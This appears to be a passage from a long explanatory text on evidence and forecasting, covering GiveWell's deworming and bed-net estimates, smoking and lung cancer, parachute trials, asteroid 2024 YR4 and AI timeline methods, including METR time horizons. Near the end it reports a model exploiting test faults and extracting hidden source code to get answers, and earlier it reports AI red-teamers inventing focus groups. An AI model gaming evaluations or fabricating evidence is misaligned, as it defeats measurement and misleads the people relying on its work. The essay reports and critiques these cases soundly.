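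Baird and colleagues (2016), in *Worms at Work*, traced the pupils about ten years later. Men from the schools treated earlier worked 17% more hours a week, and women from those schools were about a quarter more likely to have attended secondary school. After twenty years, Hamory and colleagues (2021) found that the group treated earlier had 14% higher consumption and 13% higher hourly earnings. All these results come from the same 75 schools. Floods had made worm infections there unusually heavy in 1998, so the same pills might do less elsewhere.

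Reviewers who pooled trials from many countries found little benefit. In a Cochrane review of 45 trials, Taylor-Robinson and colleagues (2015) concluded that mass treatment did not improve children's average nutrition, haemoglobin, school performance or survival. Welch and colleagues (2017) also found little or no effect in a larger set of studies. Croke and colleagues (2016), who included Kremer and Miguel, replied that earlier reviews had too little data to detect a small benefit that would still be worth the price of a pill. They estimated a weight gain of about 0.13 kg. They were right that failing to detect a small effect doesn't prove there is none, but such a small weight gain makes a 13% rise in earnings two decades later harder to explain.

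Aiken and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the original trial and found coding errors. After they corrected these, the apparent benefit to schools three to six kilometres away largely disappeared, but the fall in absence within treated schools remained. Davey and colleagues (2015) then analysed each year of the trial separately and judged the evidence on attendance to be weak. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel replied that splitting the data greatly reduced its statistical power. The dispute was about attendance in the 1990s and didn't directly affect the later earnings results, though doubts about the attendance effect weaken one explanation of how earnings could have risen.

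GiveWell's response was to keep the income result but multiply it by a replicability discount, its judgement of how much of a reported effect would survive a repeat of the study. In its models from the early 2020s, the reported gain was 0.109 in the logarithm of income, or about 11%, and the discount left 13% of it:

0.109 × 0.13 ≈ 0.014

The pupils treated earlier had received about 2.4 more years of deworming than the others, so one year of treatment raises income by 0.014 / 2.4 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%. Suppose that this gain begins eight years after treatment and lasts for 40 years, and that income loses 4% of its value for each year one has to wait for it. The 40 years are then worth about 14.5 years of income today, and the total gain is about 0.085. A doubling of income is ln 2 = 0.69 on the same scale, so a year of treatment is worth 0.085 / 0.69 ≈ 0.12 of GiveWell's units. The benchmark,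 which the Ituri figures imply buys about 0.0034 units per dollar, provides the comparison. If treating a child for a year costs $1,

0.12 / 0.0034 ≈ 35 times the benchmark

Most programmes treat children with far fewer worms than the Kenyan pupils had. If that cuts the benefit to a fifth, deworming still comes out at about 7x, compared with 54x without the replicability discount. Deworming can therefore look attractive even after GiveWell discounts its reported effect by 87%, because the pills are cheap and the benefit is assumed to last a long time. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, pointed out that the estimated gain had shrunk from one follow-up to the next, while GiveWell assumed that it stayed constant. GiveWell accepted the criticism and thought that correcting for it would lower the estimate by 10% to 30%.

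A factor of 13% could mean that deworming has a small effect everywhere, or that there is about a one in eight chance that the effect is as large as reported and otherwise no effect. On the second reading, a donation to deworming most likely achieves nothing but is still a good bet on average, the kind of bet Wildeford disliked. GiveWell removed deworming charities from its list of top charities in 2022 to reserve the list for programmes it had more confidence in, but it remained willing to fund deworming with other money.

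### How GiveWell checks its estimates

Until recently GiveWell seldom checked whether its estimates had been right, which it called a weakness of its approach in 2023. It has since reviewed several past grants. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a GiveWell webinar on the results, describes a $17 million grant to a charity that pays Nigerian parents small sums to have their children vaccinated. GiveWell staff had expected the grant to avert about 4,000 deaths and now think it averted about 8,000, mainly because the cost per child was half what they had predicted. A fall in the value of the Nigerian currency was one reason for the lower cost. Staff got the 8,000 figure by putting new costs and enrolment numbers into the model rather than by counting deaths, so the review tested some of the inputs and left others, such as the vaccines' effect on deaths, unchanged.

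After a review of a chlorine programme, GiveWell decided not to renew its funding. It had given about $65 million for dispensers that let people treat their drinking water, and the charity's own monitoring suggested that many households used them. A separate study in Kenya found much less chlorine in the water. GiveWell and the charity then commissioned independent surveys, which showed that about a third as many people used the dispensers as GiveWell had assumed. Staff attributed most of the gap to surveyors not following the written instructions, for example on which households to visit.

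For nets in the DRC, GiveWell compared AMF's monitoring with a national household survey and with a survey it had commissioned itself. Because provinces hold their net campaigns at different times, its researchers could also compare children born shortly after a campaign with children born shortly before one. In June 2026 GiveWell reported that campaigns had cut the risk of child death by about 25%. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* gives a later figure of 16% for children born in the year after a campaign, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about a third to a rise of about 4%. GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most 14%. The result is consistent with that prediction but also with no effect, so it is useful mainly as an addition to the trials.

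The survey was more informative about how long nets last. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that more than 80% of babies slept under a net just after a campaign, about 50% did two years later, and about 20% were projected to after three years. Campaigns in the DRC run 30 to 40 months apart, so GiveWell set aside money for extra ones in up to five provinces.

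GiveWell also asks people to look for flaws in its work, a practice called red teaming. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* lists as a mistake GiveWell's old assumption, based on trials about 30 years old, that only 5% of people would get nets from other sources. The Ituri estimate uses 24%.

In 2025 GiveWell tried the same exercise with AI models. Its *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how staff gave the models research on six kinds of programme and asked for at least 15 criticisms of each. About 85% of the criticisms were misunderstandings or seemed unlikely to affect the conclusions. One cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that had never taken place. The models also gave precise estimates, with no sound basis, of how far a problem would lower cost-effectiveness. But each review took only about 75 minutes of staff time, and a few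 criticisms were worth following up, such as the suggestion that better housing might explain part of the fall in malaria credited to nets. By December staff had the impression that about 30% of criticisms were relevant, though they had not tested this systematically. In August 2026, GiveWell reported limited success with AI criticism but more with a human-supervised AI tool that catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models. Errors of that kind had produced the hundredfold mistake in the deworming estimate that Wildeford cited.

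### Forecasts in health funding

Estimates of cost per life saved also depend on forecasts of what other funders will do. In 2025 GiveWell used professional forecasters to estimate how much the United States would cut foreign aid. Such predictions affect where money for nets should go. GiveWell said that malaria funding might fall by 20% to 30%, and that countries were likely to drop prevention before treatment.

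GiveWell estimated the 5% chance that another funder would pay for Ituri during the same uncertain period. When it made the grant, it understood that the Global Fund would probably have to drop planned campaigns in two provinces of the DRC. In February 2026 the Fund's team there said that the Fund might be able to keep its original commitments after all. GiveWell also recorded predictions about the grant that it can score within a few years. It gave an 80% chance that the campaign would begin by December 2026, and a 40% chance that GiveWell would later conclude that people in Ituri use their nets at least 10% less than the national average.

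People who call nets "proven" are right that nets prevent malaria and save children's lives. But the estimate of $3,700 per life saved also depends on a modelled death rate, a guess about other funders, and several adjustments that GiveWell's staff chose by judgement. For deworming, the well-tested claim is that the pills kill worms, while the case for funding it depends mostly on one trial and how much of its result a donor is willing to believe.

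## Well-supported conclusions without trials

Hardly any doctor doubts that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody has run a trial that assigned people to smoke for thirty years. Astronomers are just as confident that a particular asteroid will miss the Earth in 2032, even though this is a single event with no comparison group. Both conclusions are at least as secure as the finding that bed nets save lives.

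### Smoking and lung cancer

Lung cancer was rare in the 19th century. New cases among British men rose about 15-fold in the early 20th century, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, a review of the evidence. Many people attributed this to better diagnosis or car exhaust. Men had also begun to smoke much more, but the two increases could have been unrelated.

Researchers looked more closely with case-control studies, which compare the pasts of people who already have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Two such studies, published in German in 1939 and 1943, found that most lung cancer patients smoked. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found far more smokers among lung cancer patients than in a matched comparison group. According to *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors*, they had suspected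 tarmac or car fumes rather than smoking.

A poorly chosen comparison group can bias a case-control study. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) gives the example of a study that asks hospital patients about recent troubles at home. A man with a perforated ulcer goes to hospital even if his wife has just left him, but a man with a simple hernia may put off his operation. Ulcer patients will therefore report more troubles at home than hernia patients even if such troubles don't cause ulcers, and repeating the study in the same way would reproduce the error.

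A cohort study avoids this problem by recording people's habits first, then seeing who falls ill. Doll and Hill sent questionnaires to British doctors and assembled a cohort of 40,701, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. The yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among non-smokers, 0.57 among doctors who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 among those who smoked 25 or more. The smokers' rates were 8, 20 and 32 times the non-smokers' rate.

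In 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General reviewed all the evidence. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a history of that work, gives a combined mortality ratio of 10.8 from seven cohort studies, whose individual ratios ranged from 4.9 to 20.2. The summary odds ratio from 25 case-control studies was 5.43. For a rare disease, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks. The committee dismissed, with good reason, two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. The company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had not recorded which workers smoked.

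Opponents, including the eminent statistician Ronald Fisher, did not accept that smoking was the cause. Some hidden trait might make people both want to smoke and prone to cancer. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that such a trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers have the trait, the ratio of their death rates is

(1 + (k − 1)p₁) / (1 + (k − 1)p₀)

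However large k is, this ratio can't exceed p₁ / p₀. To explain the 32-fold difference among the doctors, the trait would have to be at least 32 times as common among the heaviest smokers as among non-smokers. Even if every heavy smoker had it, at most about 3% of non-smokers could. It would also have to become steadily more common as people smoked more. Hill thought researchers would easily detect a trait so closely tied to smoking, and he saw no reason to take seriously a critic who merely said that one might exist. He was more cautious about heart disease, because smokers died of coronary thrombosis at most twice as often as non-smokers, and diet or lack of exercise could more easily explain a difference that small.

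Bed nets have an even smaller effect. In the trials, children without nets died about 1.2 times as often as children with them. Suppose poverty doubles a child's risk of death, and 56% of families without nets are poor, compared with 30% of families with nets. Poverty alone would then make the death rate 1.2 times as high among children without nets (1.56 / 1.30 = 1.2). Researchers needed trials of nets because ordinary differences between families could produce a gap this small.

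### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal.

| Viewpoint | Question | Hill's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the difference? | Heavy smokers died of lung cancer 20 to 30 times as often as non-smokers |
| Consistency | Have different people found it in different ways? | 29 case-control and 7 cohort studies linked smoking to lung cancer |
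| Specificity | Is it confined to certain people and diseases? | Nickel refiners had extra cancers only of the lung and nose |
| Temporality | Which came first? | A diet may cause a disease, or early disease may change the diet |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? | Lung cancer deaths rose in line with cigarettes smoked per day |
| Plausibility | Does known biology offer an explanation? | A 19th-century essayist thought it absurd to blame typhus on vermin, which do spread it |
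| Coherence | Does it fit other facts about the disease? | Lung cancer rose over the same generation as smoking |
| Experiment | Does removing the suspected cause help? | A workshop reduces its dust, and illness falls or doesn't |
| Analogy | Has something similar done similar harm? | After thalidomide, slighter evidence would do against another drug taken in pregnancy |

*The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticises the common practice of teaching this list as a set of criteria. Hill thought none of the nine was indispensable. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners at a nickel refinery in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer in ten years, when national rates implied about one death, and 11 died of nasal cancer, when they implied a fraction of one. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and Hill knew of no parallel investigation. He still had no difficulty reaching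 a verdict, because the excess was so large and specific. It was also absent among men who joined after changes at the refinery in 1923.

Hill gave considerable weight to similar results from different methods. A badly chosen comparison group could bias a case-control study of smoking, but it could not explain why smokers had a higher lung cancer death rate in the study that followed British doctors.

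He also separated the strength of the evidence from the decision to act. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes.

### Parachutes

People who think a trial is unnecessary often cite parachutes. Smith and Pell (2003), in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They jokingly suggested that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine volunteer for one. The result of such a trial is obvious without running it, because almost everyone who falls from a flying aircraft without a parachute dies, while only about one parachute jump in 90,000 is fatal.

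Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) ran a trial of parachutes, reported in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They calculated that 14 people jumping from 4,000 metres would be enough to show the benefit, whereas the trial of nets in western Kenya followed about 18,500 children. The researchers approached 92 people and enrolled 23, most of them investigators on the study. Twelve jumped with a parachute and 11 with an empty backpack. The aircraft were parked on the ground and the average drop was 0.6 metres, so none of the parachutes opened and nobody in either group died or had a major injury.

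Smith and Pell were mocking people who believe nothing without a trial. Yeh and colleagues ran their parachute trial to mock the opposite mistake of believing any trial. Their trial is an extreme case of Deaton and Cartwright's objection, since random assignment did not make the result apply to real jumps. A medical trial can have a similar problem if doctors who are sure that a treatment works keep out the patients who need it most, leaving only people who would have been fine without it.

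The parachute comparison has often misled doctors. By early 2016, articles citing Smith and Pell had likened 35 medical practices to parachutes, but researchers had completed or begun randomised trials of 22 of them. The trials supported six practices, rejected five and gave mixed results for another five. The other trials had stopped early or were still running. In the five successes with usable figures, one patient benefited for every three to nine treated, a far lower rate than with a parachute. The philosopher John Worrall had listed appendix removal among treatments that presumably nobody would ever test in a trial, but surgeons have since run four trials comparing it with antibiotics.

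Parachutes needed no trial because people have fallen from great heights both with and without them. Someone who cites parachutes to argue that AI risk needs no trial makes a similar mistake by overlooking that evidence.

### Asteroid impacts

Astronomers can estimate how often asteroid impacts large enough to end civilisation happen, even though no one has recorded one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains, can extrapolate the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. For example, if each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts eight times rarer, and impacts of some size happen once a year, then those with a million times the energy happen about once every 8⁶, or 260,000, years. Astronomers can separately estimate the frequency from telescope surveys, by counting the asteroids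 of each size that come near the Earth and working out how often orbits like theirs lead to a collision.

For a single asteroid, astronomers can estimate the chance of impact better than by using the overall frequency of impacts. They measure the asteroid's position against the stars on many nights and find the orbits that fit the measurements under the known laws of gravity. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit. A computer follows a sample of these orbits forward to the date of the close approach, and the share that hit the Earth is the impact probability.

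Astronomers running a survey telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was 40 to 90 metres across, big enough to cause severe local damage, and some of its possible orbits hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers, issues a warning when an asteroid more than about 10 metres across has over a 1% chance of impact. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives a probability of 1.2% on 27 January 2025, and IAWN issued the first warning two days later. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives 3.1% on 18 February, 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. By 23 February the probability was 0.004%.

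ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well-understood pattern. The asteroid's possible positions on the day can be pictured as a strip, all equally likely, with the Earth somewhere on it. If the strip is 80 Earth-widths long, the chance of impact is 1/80, or 1.25%. If better observations shorten the strip to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 1/32, or 3.1%. If further observations shorten the strip until the Earth is outside it, the chance drops to almost zero.

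About 31 of every 32 asteroids with a 3.1% chance of impact should miss, so the estimate was not a mistake. Someone who watched the figure climb for three weeks and expected it to keep climbing would have misread it.

Observations of 2024 YR4 had paused for about a week around the full moon, and the asteroid was very faint when they resumed. In *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) credit the fall in its impact probability in late February to observations from some of the largest telescopes on the ground. They also note that the asteroid Apophis had an impact probability of almost 3% in late 2004, but that alert ended within days, when astronomers found older images of Apophis in an archive. In a later alert, for asteroid 2025 FA22, the impact probability reached only 1 in 8,300 before observations ended the alert, according to *2024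 YR4* (2026), a search for earlier images of 2024 YR4.

After observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in May 2025, 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. Astronomers used Webb to test their prediction again in February 2026. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) report in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that the asteroid was within half a standard error of its predicted position. The new orbit passes 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and they also ruled out any impact with the Earth for the next 100 years.

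### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Experts have put the yearly chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who cite that estimate, argue that nobody should take such small numbers at face value. A scientist who calculates a probability has really calculated it on the assumption that her argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

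P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks that there is one chance in a thousand that the report has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the possible flaw, so a figure of one in a trillion in the report would have led to almost the same answer.

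The chance that the report is wrong is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be open to retraction if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

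Ord and colleagues judge how likely an argument is to fail by looking separately at its theory, model and calculations. For 2024 YR4, the theory is gravity, which astronomers have tested for centuries. The model might have left out a force that matters, so de Wit and colleagues checked the slight push that an asteroid gets from radiating the Sun's heat, and found that it added only 5% to the uncertainty. Three centres calculated the impact probability, and three groups of researchers separately measured the asteroid's position in the Webb images, which reduced the risk of calculation errors. Independent checks like these can make P(not A) very small but not zero.

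Ord and colleagues agree that an unnoticed flaw can also make a risk estimate too high, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. By the same reasoning, the possibility of a flaw should lower a near-certain forecast. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of transformative AI by 2040. A reader who thinks the model has an even chance of being sound, and who would otherwise say 20%, should arrive at 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. A sceptic who calculates a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe can't take that figure at face value either, since nobody can claim that arguments about AI fail only one time in a thousand. But the formula doesn't show that the risk is large, because someone still has to estimate P(X|not A).

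### Conditions that can replace a trial

For smoking, nickel refining and parachutes, the conclusion rested mainly on the size of the effect, which no plausible hidden difference could explain. For asteroids, it rested mainly on a known mechanism. Gravity acts the same way on an asteroid that will hit the Earth as on one that will miss, so astronomers can predict an event that nobody has seen. Many related observations helped in both fields, including dozens of studies of smokers and thousands of small impacts. Astronomers could also correct their estimate within days. None of these conditions was necessary in every case. Hill reached his verdict on nickel without a mechanism, and research on smoking lacked such quick feedback because lung cancer takes decades to develop.

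Forecasts of new technology meet some of these conditions. AI models have improved on many kinds of task by more than chance could explain. But Hill could compare smokers with non-smokers, while a forecaster has only one world to observe and must extend a trend beyond anything yet seen. Extending the trend requires a reason to think its causes will continue, and no theory of AI is as reliable as the theory of gravity. Engineers know that more computing power and data have improved models, but they can't derive from this when a model will be able to run a research laboratory, or how companies and governments would respond.

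It is also unclear which observations are relevant to AI risk. Small asteroids differ from large ones mainly in size, but AI has no agreed reference class, and accidents with present models may or may not resemble a future catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think the methods used to estimate asteroid risk can't be applied to AI, because the unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance rather than a physical system.

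Whether rapid correction is possible depends on what someone predicts. A forecaster who predicts next year's score on a programming test will find out within a year whether she was right. If she predicts a catastrophe by 2060, she learns little from its absence in 2030 unless she said in advance what should have happened by then. The forecast that AI models will be better at programming next year therefore meets most of the conditions. Supporters of the forecast that advanced AI will cause human extinction have to rely mainly on argument and on experiments with present models, because that forecast meets almost none of the conditions.

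## How forecasts of transformative technology are built

Transformative AI has never arrived, so forecasters have no past cases to count. To estimate a date, they have to start from something they can measure and add assumptions. Since 2020, they have mostly started from how long researchers have been trying to build it, how much computation a brain performs, or how fast AI models are improving.

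### Priors from elapsed effort

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) considers how likely researchers are to build AGI by 2036, given only that they have been trying since 1956, when AI became a field of its own, and have failed every year. Davidson treats this as a problem about repeated tries, and counts a program as AGI only if it costs no more than a human doing the same work.

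His simplest model makes each calendar year one try, with the same chance of success every year. If she knew that chance, past failures would teach her nothing, just as ten tails in a row teach nothing about a fair coin. But she doesn't know it, so each failed year is a reason to think it is low. If she gives the first year a chance of 1/k, then after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(k + n). To get the chance that researchers also fail in the following m years, she multiplies the yearly chances of failure:

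(k + n − 1)/(k + n) × (k + n)/(k + n + 1) × … × (k + n + m − 2)/(k + n + m − 1)

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (k + n − 1)/(k + n + m − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

m / (k + n + m − 1)

In 2021, n was 65, and 16 years remained through 2036. With k = 2 the chance is 16/82, or about 20%, and with k = 300 it is 16/380, or about 4%.

| k | Chance of success in the first 50 years | Chance of 65 failures in a row | Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2021 |
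|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 100 | 34% | 60% | 9% |
| 300 | 14% | 82% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 94% | 1.5% |

The value k = 2 comes from Laplace's 18th-century rule for someone who knows nothing about the process. This value implies that 98% of ambitious research projects succeed within 50 years, which is implausible given the history of technology. Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because he chooses k using some general knowledge, such as how often researchers have achieved comparable goals, but deliberately leaves out everything about how AI research is going.

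The calendar fixes n and m, so the forecaster chooses only k. When k is 300 or more, it makes up most of the denominator, and doubling it nearly halves the answer. The record of failure is strong evidence against k = 2, which gave such a long run of failures only a 1.5% chance, but it hardly distinguishes 300 from 1,000. A forecaster who began by thinking k = 2 and k = 300 equally likely should by 2021 have given k = 300 a probability of about 98%, for a combined forecast of 4.5%. To choose among the larger values, the forecaster has to settle on a reference class.

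A forecaster also has to decide what counts as a try. If a try is a fixed amount of research or computing power instead of a year, a growing field makes more tries each year, and the chance of success by 2036 rises. Davidson weighed several such definitions and reached a central estimate of about 8%, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%.

*Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* is an illustrated guide to the model, posted on the forum LessWrong. One reader accepted the idea of yearly tries but thought the starting probability was meaningless, arguing that no particular year was clearly the first try and that a probability assigned to the first try gives no information about later ones. This objection is strongest for k = 2 and weaker for larger values, because a forecaster can at least compare k = 300 with how long other inventions took.

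The model also doesn't account for progress in AI. By the start of 2026 there had been 70 failures and 11 years remained, so with k = 300 the chance of AGI by 2036 had fallen to 11/380, or about 3%. Someone who relied on this method alone would have lowered their forecast over five years in which AI models learned to write most kinds of software. It is best used as a starting point for people who have not yet looked at AI itself, which is how Karnofsky used it in his argument about the burden of proof.

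### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked at how AI models work in a 2020 draft report that asked when companies would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative model. She reasoned that the human brain gives a rough idea of the amount required, because it is the only example of a system that can do everything such a model would need to do.

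The first input is how much computation a brain performs. A common estimate is 10¹⁵ operations a second, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The second is how much computation it takes to train a system that capable, and Cotra used several comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate it. A person reaches about 30 years of age in a billion (10⁹) seconds, so her brain has by then performed

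10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

That would be enough if machines learned as efficiently as children do. At the other extreme, engineers might have to repeat the work of evolution, which Cotra estimated at about 10⁴¹ operations by adding up the activity of all our ancestors' nervous systems. Most of her other anchors fall in between. For the most important ones, she assumed an artificial neural network about as powerful as the brain and used existing networks to estimate how much training it would need.

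That amount depends heavily on how long the model must work before it gets feedback. A language model gets feedback after every word it predicts. A model that learned to run research projects only from their results might wait months, so each lesson would take far more computation. Cotra had to guess how much of the training could use quick feedback. She also had to decide how much to trust each anchor. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she spread 90% of her confidence over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

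The last step uses falling costs to convert the computation a model needs into a date. Suppose that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and that better training methods also halve the amount needed every 2.5 years. The cost of training a given model then halves every 15 months. If a transformative model needed 10³² operations, it would have cost $10¹⁵ in 2020, more than the world economy produces in a year. About 17 years later, it would cost around $100 billion, which a few companies or governments might pay. If the model needed a thousand times as much computation, it would reach that price only about 12 years later.

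Cotra's date range was therefore much narrower than her range for computation. Her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* gives her 2020 results as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She assumes costs fall at a steady rate, but the rate is a judgement. If better methods halved the requirement every year in the example above, instead of every 2.5 years, the wait would fall from 17 years to less than 10.

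Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked the whole approach. He thought engineers would build AI that worked quite unlike a brain, so the amount of computation a brain uses was a poor guide to how much AI would need. Similarly, measuring the energy birds use would not have shown when aeroplanes would appear. Scott Alexander's review of the dispute, *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, gives both sides.

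Karnofsky defended the model in 2021 as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. In the example, evolution as a whole involved 10¹⁷ times as much computation as a human lifetime, a gap that takes about 56 halvings of cost, or 70 years, to cover. Someone who thinks the true requirement lies between those extremes, and that costs will keep falling, should expect companies to be able to afford it sometime this century. This partly answers Yudkowsky, because the bound does not depend on exactly how AI resembles a brain. But it gives up most of the precision that made the forecast interesting, and the bound fails if costs stop falling or if computation turns out not to be the main obstacle.

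Cotra changed her own estimate within two years. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her estimate moved earlier because she had lowered the bar for what a transformative model must be able to do, thought that training with quick feedback might go further, and had seen faster progress than she expected. Regulation and the need for enormous investment were reasons to expect later dates. One reader of the update noted an omission. The original report had followed early research in which a network's size was the best guide to its ability, but the "Chinchilla" results of 2022 showed that the amount of training data mattered more than people had thought.

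Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra was right, against most of her critics at the time, that larger models and more computation would produce an AI boom. It also judges her headline date, around the 2050s, no longer plausible, because most people in the debate now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. This judgment rests on a comparison with other forecasts, since transformative AI has not arrived and nobody can yet score the date itself.

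### How METR measures progress

Both methods above estimate how far away the goal is. Forecasters who extend trends instead measure how fast AI models are improving, most often with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how researchers calculate it.

They collect well over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an answer that a program can check. They pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks they have no reliable human time and ask experts to estimate one. Then they give the model the same instructions and tools and run it six times on each task. Finally, they fit a curve that relates its success to the human time t:

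P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t = h, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on 4-hour tasks.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, not to how long the model works by itself. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and results vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's testers came to each task without background, so they worked at the pace of a new hire or a freelancer. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work as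 well as an experienced employee.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives estimates for several. The last column shows how long each would take to raise the horizon from 16 hours to 167, about a month of full-time work, which is log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

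| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 10 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | about 15 months |
| 2019 | about 196 days | almost 4-fold | about 22 months |

Starting the data in 2024 limits it to the most relevant models, but there are fewer of them, so the forecast depends heavily on the latest points. Starting in 2019 provides more data but includes years when companies trained models differently. The choice depends on why one thinks progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, attributes much of the speedup to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies had been raising the share of their computing power used for it. Because they can't keep raising that share forever, the commentary forecast that progress would slow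 in 2026 or 2027.

The latest points are also the least certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, researchers need tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and this model completed some of the hardest ones they had. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. The calculation from 16 to 167 hours therefore starts at the upper limit of what METR considered reliable.

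In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected it exploiting faults in the tests more often than any public model it had run with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. The measured horizon depended so heavily on how the researchers scored runs that involved cheating that they could not give a reliable figure.

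The forum commenter's complaint that hardly anyone had tried to check METR's results was out of date by the end of 2026. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models progressed through most of this easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so METR's chart overstates their progress in those years and understates the later gains.

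*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR treats these times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts, and it leaves out failed attempts. The reanalysis found that doubling times changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move a forecast by 1.2 doublings, or 3.5 to 8 months at the doubling times in the table. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

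These checks make it harder to dismiss the trend as an accident of METR's statistics, but they can't show that it applies to other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success on real research tasks inside the company rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October they still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although the best models had long had horizons of many hours on METR's tests. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

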